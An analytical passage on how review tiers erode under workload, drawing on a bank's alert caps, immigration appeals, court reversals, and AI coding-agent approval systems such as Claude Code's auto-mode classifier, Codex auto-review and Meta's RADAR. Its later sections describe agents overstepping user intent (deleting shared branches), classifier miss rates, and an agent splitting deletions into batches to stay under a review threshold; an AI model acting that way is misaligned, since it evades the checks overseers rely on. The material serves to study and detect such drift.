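A 2015 consent order with the OCC required the bank to search its past transactions. These "look-backs" mostly covered the six months before the bank fixed each weakness. They produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million.

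| Weakness in monitoring | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on alerts | 1,528 | Over $318 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | Over $380 million |
| Transfers through a large money transmitter | 431 | Over $12 million |

The caps caused 72% of the late reports, but those reports covered less than half of the money. A late report on a high-risk customer or a cash vault covered about $2.3 million on average, compared with about $200,000 for one caused by the caps. Which weakness looks worst depends on whether one counts reports or dollars, and neither figure measures the harm to victims of any crimes.

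About one new alert in eleven led to a report, a far lower rate than in the bank's earlier tests. The tests sampled activity just below the bank's alert cutoff, where suspicious transactions should be most common, while the look-backs reached further down and also covered other weaknesses. The tests indicated that the cutoff was in the wrong place, but they did not show that half of everything the bank ignored was reportable. The look-backs gave a better idea of how much reportable activity lay below the cutoff, though they covered only part of the period, and FinCEN expected a search of the rest to find many more cases.

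The bank also had weaknesses that below-threshold testing could not have found. Before July 2014, its software did not monitor Western Union transfers sent from its branches by people without an account, so these transfers could not appear in a sample of near misses. Another rule blocked any new alert on an account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 review of just three rules estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 useful alerts.

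An outside consultant hired by the bank checked the caps by sampling 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but that nobody was going to examine because they fell below the limits. The consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 50%, which is high for unexamined activity even at the low end.

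In February 2018 the OCC (2018) imposed a $75 million penalty, and U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but treated all except $70 million as covered by the forfeiture. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. The case became public because regulators caught the bank, so it cannot show how often banks cap their alerts or how much other banks miss. This selection bias matters less for the test results, because the bank's staff produced them before the investigation began.

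### An alert that did get a review

The Justice Department also faulted the bank for failing to report the activity of a longtime customer, Scott Tucker. From 2008 to 2012 his companies made about 5 million short-term loans, some at interest rates of 700% or more, in violation of many states' laws. Most of the revenue, more than $2 billion, passed through accounts at U.S. Bank. In October 2017 a federal court convicted Tucker of racketeering, fraud and money laundering.

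The caps do not explain all of this failure. In April 2011 the software flagged an account linked to Tucker's brother for a series of cash withdrawals. An analyst investigated and sent the branch a list of questions. A branch employee replied that he was hesitant to contact such a valuable customer. The analyst had 30 days to deal with the alert and closed it without a report before getting a substantive answer. A manager who handled the relationship then wrote back, but did not explain the withdrawals.

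Below-threshold testing uses full review as the standard for judging a lighter one, so it understates what gets through if full reviews also miss things. In the Tucker case, the alert was above the threshold, but a deadline and a bank employee's reluctance to upset a customer hindered the review. Lowering the threshold would have done little about either problem.

### One board member instead of three

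The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, hears appeals from immigration judges' decisions. In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear its backlog of about 56,000 cases. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) recounts that the following month the Board extended a "streamlined" process to all asylum and deportation appeals. Cases that would previously have gone to three members now normally went to one, who could uphold the immigration judge's ruling without giving an opinion.

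The reform's announced purpose was to clear the backlog, so the backlog plainly led to the choice of a lower tier. That link was unclear in the permitting cases. Like Congress's drilling exclusions, the reform lowered the tier openly, so it was not boundary drift.

The Board roughly doubled its output almost immediately. It upheld deportation more often, and more than half of its decisions were summary orders without explanation. People also appealed a much larger share of its decisions to the federal courts.

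These changes do not show that single members made more mistakes. The backlog may have contained weaker cases than usual. A member working alone may have found it easier to uphold a ruling than to overturn it, because upholding it required no explanation. Immigrants may have appealed more often because more of them lost, because they could not see why they had lost, or because the decisions were worse. The Board could have distinguished between these explanations by sending a random sample of cases to both a single member and a panel of three, but it moved nearly all its cases to the new process at once.

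The reform also shifted much of the backlog to the federal courts. Judged by its own output, the Board had succeeded, because federal judges were doing the extra work. Appeals courts must act on every case that reaches them, and one judge in the western states said his court gained 14,000 cases overnight. Huang found no sign that the officials behind the reform had expected this shift.

Lawyers still disagree over who should control whether a case goes to one Board member or three. *The Dangers of Streamlining Immigration* (Giza, 2018) argues that federal appeals courts should be able to review the decision to send a case to one member. In February 2026 the government issued another rule on the Board's appeal procedures. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *CGRS Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026) opposes the rule as unlawful.

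### Fewer reversals in unrelated cases

Bert Huang, a law professor at Columbia, used the surge in immigration cases to study what happened to the rest of the federal appeals courts' work. These courts, known as circuits, each review the decisions of trial courts in a group of states. The surge was concentrated in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their total caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other circuits changed much less.

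Huang compared the outcomes of civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, employment and copyright. Immigration appeals go straight from the Board to the appeals courts, so they could not have crowded the trial courts and altered the civil cases that came from there. He left out the immigration appeals themselves because the Board's reform had probably changed their quality as well as their number, and he left out criminal and prisoner cases because major changes in the law affected them in the same period.

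He then compared the change in the reversal rate in the two flooded circuits with the change in nine others, from late 1997 to late 2005. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed in all the circuits at once. He counted a case as reversed if the appeals court undid any part of the trial court's decision or sent the case back.

Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the reversal rate in each was about four percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a reduction of roughly a third. The rate in the other circuits stayed fairly flat.

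In an earlier episode, five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant by the spring of 1998, and its chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell as the vacancies accumulated and rose again after the Senate filled four of them later that year. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents rose in both periods.

Judges apply formal standards that specify how closely to examine each type of ruling. The rapid fall and recovery in 1998 probably happened too fast for a change in those standards to explain them. More likely, the courts gave less scrutiny under the same stated standards, much as a reviewer can shorten each review without moving a case to a lower tier. Huang calls the resulting differences between circuits "silent splits" because readers of the courts' opinions would not notice them. Litigants do not seem to have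 noticed either, since the number of civil appeals they filed declined gently, as it did in other circuits.

Some of the harm therefore fell on people with no connection to immigration. A company appealing a contract ruling in New York was less likely to win because the Justice Department had decided to speed up deportation cases. A study of only the Board's own cases would have missed this harm.

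### How far to trust the court study

A change in the mix of civil cases could have lowered the reversal rate without any change in the judges' work. Huang tested for this by leaving out cases in which people represented themselves, and then also cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers may have moved to immigration work. The estimated fall in these narrower groups was still 3.6 to 6.7 points, which makes a change in case mix a less likely explanation, although the court data contain little detail about each case.

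The reversal rate also covers all appeals that ended, including those dismissed before judges considered the merits. It could therefore fall because courts dismissed more cases early, which would also be a form of lighter review, or because more parties settled, which would not be lighter review.

The large number of cases makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. Only two courts received the surge, and standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty when so few groups are affected. The estimate also depends on whether reversals would have kept rising without the surge. They had been rising partly because the Second Circuit was recovering from its vacancies. For the main figures, Huang assumes the rise would have stopped. If it had continued, the surge would account for a fall of more than five points.

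The legal scholar Shay Lavie disagrees about the Ninth Circuit. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, Lavie analysed the same data and found that the Second Circuit reversed fewer civil cases, while the Ninth adapted its procedures, with slightly fewer dissents and slightly more published opinions. The finding is therefore more secure for the Second Circuit, for which there is also evidence from 1998. Huang warns against assuming that a surge of the same size would have the same effect elsewhere.

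### Whether a missing reversal is a missed error

A busy court that reverses fewer decisions may be leaving more errors uncorrected. Jon Newman, a senior judge of the Second Circuit, rejected that inference in a reply to Lavie, arguing that "a decline in reversal rate does not indicate a decline in quality" (Newman 2017). He was defending his own court, but an appeals court can also be wrong when it reverses.

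Huang argues that appeals judges are not necessarily better lawyers than trial judges, and that their main advantage is having more time to think. If a heavier caseload takes away that time, it may be sensible for them to defer to the trial judge more often. Ordering an overloaded court to keep reversing as often as before might then introduce errors instead of correcting them.

In an invented example, a court with enough time reverses 130 of every 1,000 decisions, correctly in 110 cases and wrongly in 20. Under pressure it reverses only 90. If 75 of those are correct and 15 are wrong, the court leaves 35 more errors standing and avoids five bad reversals, for a net 30 more wrong outcomes. If all 90 are correct, it leaves 20 more errors standing and avoids 20 bad reversals, so the number of wrong outcomes stays the same. The reversal rate falls by four percentage points in both cases.

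Some judges' accounts support the more worrying explanation. Ruggero Aldisert, an appeals judge, warned that courts may uphold some decisions because a reversal requires a researched opinion, which takes time. Richard Posner, another appeals judge, once suggested that growing caseloads meant appeals courts corrected fewer errors, but later wrote that he had no impression that quality had fallen. Both judges were experienced, but they were giving impressions and had not measured the errors.

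### Measuring what was missed

The bank's staff and consultants reviewed cases that would otherwise have gone unreviewed, so their figures measure what the bank missed by its own reporting standard. The evidence from the courts and the Board measures changes in outcomes.

| Evidence | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests | A full investigation of activity that would normally get none | Missed reports just below the line |
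| U.S. Bank's look-backs | Past transactions searched again without the caps and other gaps | Missed reports in selected periods |
| Huang's study | Circuits with a surge and circuits without one | A fall in reversals caused by workload |
| The 2002 immigration reform | The Board before and after the change | Changes in output, results and onward appeals |

The court study gives stronger evidence of cause, because it has a comparison group and the judges did not create the surge. The bank's tests do not by themselves show why the bank set its cutoff where it did. That evidence comes from memos and emails, which investigators could obtain but most outside researchers never see.

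The courts could combine both methods. During a surge, they could give a random sample of the decisions they had upheld to a second panel with more time, without telling it the first panel's result. If the second panel chose to reverse these decisions much more often than two unhurried panels normally disagree, lighter review would probably be leaving errors in place.

Such a test can also support less review. If U.S. Bank had found one reportable item per 200 tested, it would have had a good argument for keeping its limits, or for testing the alerts just above the cutoff to see whether it could investigate fewer. People who think too many cases were in the top tier need this kind of evidence as much as those who fear there were too few.

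Either method is harder to apply to chemical safety. Staff in the US Environmental Protection Agency's new chemicals programme have alleged that managers altered or hurried assessments to clear a backlog. Even if all the allegations are true, they do not establish how many harmful substances went on sale. Illness may appear decades after an approval, in people who do not know what they were exposed to, so counting known harms would be of little use to regulators in the meantime. Regulators could instead ask toxicologists to reassess samples of chemicals approved during the backlog and during a quieter period, without telling them which were which. The comparison would show whether assessments made during the backlog missed more warning signs, but not whether anyone became ill.

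## How AI approval pipelines sort work, and what has changed under load

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using other software. When an agent writes code, people may have to approve its actions before it takes them and review the finished code before it joins the main program. During 2026, companies moved much of both the approvals and the reviews from people to software, while the amount of work grew quickly. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

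Volume and automatic approval could rise together without one causing the other. A company may automate approvals because they are tedious, because the software has improved or because a competitor has done so. The view that backlogs erode classification needs evidence that a queue grew and that cases then received less review because of it.

### Which actions need approval

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could write rules to pre-approve certain commands, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer setting, auto mode, which sorts actions into three tiers.

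| Actions | Check before they run |
|---|---|
| Reading files, searching text and using other tools that cannot change anything, plus commands the user has pre-approved with narrow rules | None |
| Creating or editing files inside the project folder | None, because the user can see and undo the edits later |
| Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | A second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action |

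The classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or sending internal data outside the company. It also judges whether the user authorised the action. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development, and the agent prepared to delete the copies on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

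Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands without review. It has to request approval for anything else. Since April 2026, users have been able to send those requests to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this setting changes who reviews the requests without giving Codex more permissions. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the second agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

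The sandbox keeps most actions out of the review queue. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. In the manual setting, each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until a person answered, which would take two hours in total at ten seconds per answer. With auto-review, a second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so only three reached the user.

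The same 720 actions still needed approval, so the sandbox boundary did not move. Whether the actions received less review than before depends on how carefully people had been reading the prompts.

### What users did with the prompts

Users approved nearly all of the requests. Anthropic first put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. As with change boards, this could mean that users approved carelessly or that the requests were harmless. Users rejected 39% of plans, the outlines an agent proposes before starting work, so they did not approve everything by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the design, without seeing any danger in it.

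Many users also reduced the number of prompts permanently. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that pre-approved shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything its user can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

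These rules resemble boundary drift, because a user who writes one to silence a prompt on a busy afternoon still has it in the settings file months later, usually without a note of the reason. Both companies blame the interruptions. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same response at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

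Anthropic and OpenAI both made these claims while introducing a replacement for the prompts, and neither shows that users wrote broad rules after receiving many prompts. Some programmers may write such rules on the first day for convenience. The pressure also differs from an ordinary backlog because an agent stops and waits for the one person using it, so a company cannot fix the problem by hiring reviewers.

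### How approval habits change with experience

Anthropic studied how its users' habits change over time in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), republished by The Greek Courier. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time.

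This could reflect growing trust, or users gradually getting the software to work as they had always wanted. The Greek Courier's version includes the second explanation, because the default setting required approval for every action and users had to learn how to change it. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before.

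Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with about 5% among people with ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong. That suits file edits, which the user can undo, but it doesn't protect against a single command that deletes a database. The newsletter Latent Space reports that, in the same study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible and about 73% appeared to have some human involvement. These figures include uses beyond Claude Code.

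At that rate, a session of 500 actions would contain four irreversible ones. The best argument for fewer prompts is that a user could study four requests properly but not 500. That argument holds only if the software can identify the four irreversible actions.

### A test with 1,053 people

To compare people with the auto mode classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed.

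The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the most direct evidence in this field that reviewers check less as requests accumulate, even though the official level of review stays the same. It is not conclusive, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and Anthropic does not report placing it at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

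Fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. Even early in a session, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. The rarity of dangerous commands is unlikely to explain all of the rest, since the radiologists missed only 30% of rare cancers. The testers were paid strangers responding to prompts in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they were probably less attentive than engineers protecting their own systems. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product.

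A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the test, but users chose their own mode, and the rates apply only to flagged sessions.

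If these results hold for ordinary users, replacing the prompts removes little protection, because the prompts provided little. That supports the view that too much was in the top tier, but it doesn't show that the tier once worked and then got worse under load.

### What the classifier lets through

The classifier's errors show a trade-off between interruptions and safety. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A second stage then reasons at length about everything the first stage flagged. With both stages, wrong blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

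Adding the second stage removed about 81 wrong blocks per 1,000 harmless actions, but it made the classifier miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission.

Anthropic made this choice because it wanted the agent to work without constant interruption. It would have wanted that even for a user with a single task, so a queue did not cause the result. The result is also not boundary drift, because Anthropic published the choice with its figures.

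The engineering account describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and as an improvement for people who had switched the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments. By August the company had made it the default on several subscription plans, arguing that it was safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode can be worse for careful users and still safer for typical ones, but the default applies to both. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

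The new default increased review for some users. While auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest pre-approval rules, so commands that used to run unchecked now go to the classifier. Users who had chosen another default keep it, including those who chose to run with no checks.

OpenAI gives users a way to reduce the number of approval requests without making the reviewer more lenient. If too many routine actions need approval, it recommends changing the sandbox first, for example by pre-approving the exact command that runs a project's tests. It warns against broad rules such as one covering all of Python. People who think the top tier is too full would want an organisation to shrink it this way, by removing a defined group of harmless cases and leaving the rest alone.

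### A review queue at a firm that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happened to a queue comes from a study by He and colleagues of a software firm that set a target of doubling its output. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from an average of 21.2 before the target to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

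The slowest changes took longer as volume grew. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to completion rose to a peak of about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. But reviewers had not caught up. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Over the same period, a much smaller share of pull requests received such a comment.

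The overall delay shrank because fewer changes went through the slow line. In their words, the firm "handled the queue by routing work around substantive human review". The queue grew first and review became lighter afterward, as the erosion view predicts.

The link between the queue and the introduction of AI reviewers still rests on timing. AI reviewers were improving in the same months, and the firm was enthusiastic about AI, so it might have introduced them without a queue. Volume also kept rising until the study ended, so nobody can yet tell whether human review would return in a quiet period.

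The study recorded how each pull request was reviewed, distinguishing written comments from silent approvals, but not how risky it was. It therefore cannot show whether the firm kept its fullest review for the most dangerous changes. It suggests that the firm was not sorting by whether a person or AI wrote the code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written by AI were as likely to receive a human review as the others. By the end, though, about 90% of changes carried the label, which left few others for comparison.

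The company decided to send some changes to AI review and automatic approval, although the study does not report the company's justification. The growth in approvals without comment came from individual reviewers, each deciding how closely to look. This growth fits the idea of drift better, and a manager would not find it by reading the review policy.

Merge rates fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially stable. Besides counting reversed changes, they checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes after merging them. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were mostly busier overall. The test cannot show whether a fix repaired the merged change.

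### Review in open-source projects and AI laboratories

Other studies have also found that much AI-written code gets little human attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool closed without any explicit review. Of them, 67.5% came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these people's changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, whereas a system that sorted by risk would probably do the reverse. The findings do not show whether the projects had a backlog at the time.

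*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of AI-generated code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review and that software does much of the reviewing of the rest. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can be true because the second study counts only changes that someone discussed. Reviewers may be spending more effort on a smaller selection of AI-written changes, which could be a good way to sort the work if they pick the dangerous ones.

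Most of the evidence from inside AI laboratories is what staff say. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One person's remark cannot show how common the habit is or whether a queue caused it. The paper notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people intervene in agents' work, but that neither company has said how low human involvement would have to fall before it would slow down.

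### Meta relaxes a risk threshold

Meta gave its backlog as the reason for reviewing less. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year and that the average change more than doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

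Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without waiting for a person. It first filters changes by where they came from. Changes to financial-reporting code, for example, always go to people, while simple mechanical edits can skip individual review once someone has vetted the method that produces them. Next, a model scores each change's risk of causing a failure in Meta's live systems. A threshold of 20 means only the safest 20% of changes qualify. The usual threshold is 5 for changes that people write and 20 for most AI-generated ones.

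Some AI tools run repeated tasks from a fixed set of instructions, and Meta allows a threshold of 50 for approved tasks. To be eligible, a task needs 60 days without a serious failure, few reversals, and few rejections by people. Each task also has a daily limit. A language model then reads each change and must rate its confidence that every part is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. For changes that people write, RADAR may let the author release the code at once and have a colleague review it later. Changes that pass stricter checks don't need human review.

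While tuning the system, Meta raised a threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. If the score alone decided every case, the share going to people would drop from 75% to 50%. With 51% more changes, people would then receive about as many as before. The real effect was probably different, because the threshold did not apply to every source of changes and the other checks send many back to people. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how far a threshold has to move to keep reviewers' workload steady during growth of this size.

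RADAR has released more than 331,000 changes. Those it reviewed caused serious failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the threshold did not reduce safety. But like the FCA's comparison of emergency and ordinary changes, this one compares different kinds of changes, because RADAR handles the changes that a model has already picked out as safe.

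A good scoring model would produce a large gap in failure rates even if automatic review were useless. To explain the score, the paper gives the example of a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious failures. The flagged changes would then fail at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a more than thirteenfold gap before any review. Experts at Meta also examined each failure and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is more relevant evidence, although people judging afterwards may underestimate what a reviewer would have noticed.

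The most important changes for judging the new threshold are those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which used to need more review. Adams and colleagues report failures only for all RADAR changes together, so good results in the safest quarter could mask problems in the next. They give an approval rate of 60.31% after the threshold changed but none from before. They also claim that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Perhaps they mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long.

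This is one of the clearest cases of a company lowering the level of review because of a backlog. The decision was openly described and had safeguards, so it fits the argument for reviewing less under load better than the account of unnoticed erosion. But that argument also requires the threshold to come back down when the queue shrinks, and Adams and colleagues describe no rule for this. They suggest instead that companies can gradually relax cautious thresholds as their confidence grows, although confidence based on the safest quarter of changes is weak evidence about the next quarter.

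Using a percentile is also a problem if Meta recalculates the percentiles from current changes, because half will then pass the score test even in a month when all of them are riskier than usual. U.S. Bank's fixed number of alerts had a similar flaw.

Meta also reviews whether new products and features might harm users' privacy or safety, and in May 2025 NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. If that description is right, the plan takes cases out of a top tier that was too full. But its accuracy depends on where Meta draws the line between low-risk and complex cases, and an outsider would need a sample of the automated decisions to check that. Meta said it aimed to streamline decisions, which a company may want even without a backlog.

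### Projects that demanded more

Some open-source projects reacted to the surge in AI-written code by making it harder to submit. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI help, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Another study found that scarce reviewer attention was one reason for such policies.

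Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries with experience of code review. Most did not object to AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, an explanation, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else, review it more strictly or reject it. These are self-reports about hypothetical and remembered cases, so they may overstate how carefully respondents review.

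Here high volume led projects to ask more of submitters, while at the software firm it led to less review. One likely reason is that volunteers who run a project can refuse work, whereas an employee whose company measures merged changes has little freedom to turn a colleague away. Both groups, like staff in emergency departments, may have done whatever eased their own load. A study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Some of the rejected changes were probably poor, but the added demands also make it harder for honest newcomers to get their work accepted.

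### A safety promise changed by competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that a new version of the policy dropped this pledge and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

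Anthropic's new policy weakened a much more important check than a permission prompt. The reason for the change was the speed of Anthropic's rivals, not the number of cases waiting. Anthropic published the policy, so the change was not boundary drift either. Hiring more reviewers might have shortened the queues at Meta or at the firm that doubled its output, but it would not have removed Anthropic's reason.

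## Signals that would show a tier boundary drifting

To find boundary drift, a company has to look in its own records, because nobody announces it. By contrast, Meta published its looser risk threshold and Anthropic published its weaker policy, so anyone can argue about those decisions.

Suppose a model sorts an AI agent's actions into two tiers. Low-tier actions run immediately, while top-tier actions wait for a person, who can also move them to the low tier. For every action, the company needs to record the time, the requested action, the tier the model proposed, the final tier, who decided it, how many actions were waiting for review then, and the versions of the rules and the model. The number waiting for review is easy to leave out, and nobody can reconstruct it a year later.

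The company should also keep each team's figures separate, because a company-wide average could hide a change in one team. Adams and colleagues write that each organisation within Meta can set its own risk threshold, and that one relaxed its threshold for bot-made changes so far that the score no longer restricts those changes.

### Whether the tier follows the queue

A regression can test whether actions get less review when more of them are waiting. It estimates

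log(odds of the top tier) = a + b·Q + c·X

where Q is the number of actions waiting when the action arrived and X stands for the action's features, such as the type of command and the files it touches. The regression estimates a, b and c from the data, much as Chen and colleagues did for triage levels and the number of patients. If b is zero, the tier does not depend on the queue. If b is −0.01, each waiting action multiplies the odds of the top tier by about 0.99. A kind of action that goes to the top tier 10% of the time when 20 actions are waiting would then go there only 3.9% of the time when 120 are.

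Case mix can produce the same result. If a nightly job sends thousands of harmless actions, the queue is longest when few of the arriving actions deserve review. Including the type of command in X helps, but X can only account for features that the company recorded. A better check is to run the regression on the model's proposed tiers as well as the final ones. The model has no information about the queue, so if its proposals also fall as the queue grows, while its version and threshold stay the same, the incoming actions have probably changed. If only the final tiers fall, people are moving actions down. Days when reviewers are off sick are also useful, because they lengthen the queue without changing what the agents do.

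The override log shows more directly what reviewers are doing, but it is biased. Reviewers never see low-tier actions, so they can only move actions down, however careful they are. To correct this, the company has to hold a constant random share of low-tier actions for review and mix them into the queue unmarked. Suppose reviewers then move 40 actions down and 20 up in a quiet week, and 90 down and 15 up in a busy one. The ratio of downward to upward overrides has risen from two to six. The quiet-week ratio is no cause for alarm, because a cautious model puts too many actions in the top tier and reviewers rightly move some down. The rise suggests pressure, unless the busy week also brought more harmless actions.

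Another warning is a top tier that stays the same size while volume grows, as with U.S. Bank's 500 alerts a month, although this can also happen for a good reason, for example if all the growth came from harmless actions. The company should count the actions sent for review, not the reviews finished, because any team with a backlog finishes as many reviews as it can. If actions arrive independently and risk alone decides their tier, a daily count that averages 100 should vary by about ten in either direction. A count that stays between 98 and 102 for a month points to a quota.

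A cap on the light route is less worrying. Meta limits how many changes from each automated task can skip review each day, with limits as high as 2,000.

### Cases shaped to fit the lower tier

If a rule sends every code change of 100 lines or more to a person, the company can count changes by length. Suppose 300 changes have 80 to 89 lines, 400 have 90 to 99, and 150 have 100 to 109. Longer changes are usually rarer, so the counts should fall gradually. The cluster just under 100 suggests that someone is keeping changes below the limit.

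Splitting an action to stay under a review threshold is harder to see, because each piece looks ordinary. An agent that needs approval to delete more than 100 records might delete 250 in batches of 90, 90 and 70. To detect this, the company has to group actions by task and apply the rule to each task's total.

Neither pattern proves evasion. Small changes are good practice, and a company may have told its agents to work in small steps. Some tools also have default limits just below a cut-off. If the cut-off is a score, the scoring model may give certain numbers more often than others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that one model gave the same score to 93% of the research proposals it rated, even though it wrote a different justification for each. Many confidence ratings of exactly 8, the lowest that allows approval, from Meta's automated reviewer could have a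 similar explanation. For change size, one test is to move the cut-off to 80 lines for a random half of projects. If the cluster in those projects moves to just under 80, people or agents are responding to the rule.

Fast routes need a different measure. *Emergency Modifications*, guidance for American bank examiners, accepts a shortened approval for urgent software changes but calls for managers to complete a detailed evaluation "as soon as possible after implementation". For each month's fast-route cases, a company can calculate the share that received this later review within, say, 14 days. Counting all the cases still awaiting review would be misleading, because it would include recent ones that managers have not had time to review.

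The share of actions that nobody reviews is the fast route's share of cases multiplied by the share of those cases that get no later review. If the fast route grows from 3% to 6% of 100,000 actions, and the share of its cases without a later review grows from 10% to 40%, the number of actions that nobody reviews rises from 300 to 2,400.

Use of a fast route can rise for good reasons, such as more outages. Late reviews can look complete when they are not, as at the embassy whose board approved 33 changes in one day, so the log should show how long each review took. Waived reviews, which Meta allows for some changes, need a separate column, because a company that removed them from its figures could report fewer missed reviews while people looked at less code.

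### Rule edits and recovery

A company can list every edit to its thresholds, pre-approved commands and reviewer instructions, mark whether each one increased or reduced review, and compare the dates with the backlog. If ten edits reduced review and nine of them were made on days when the backlog was above its median, the chance of at least nine doing so by luck is about 1%. The chance is higher if several edits were made in the same week, because those edits are not independent.

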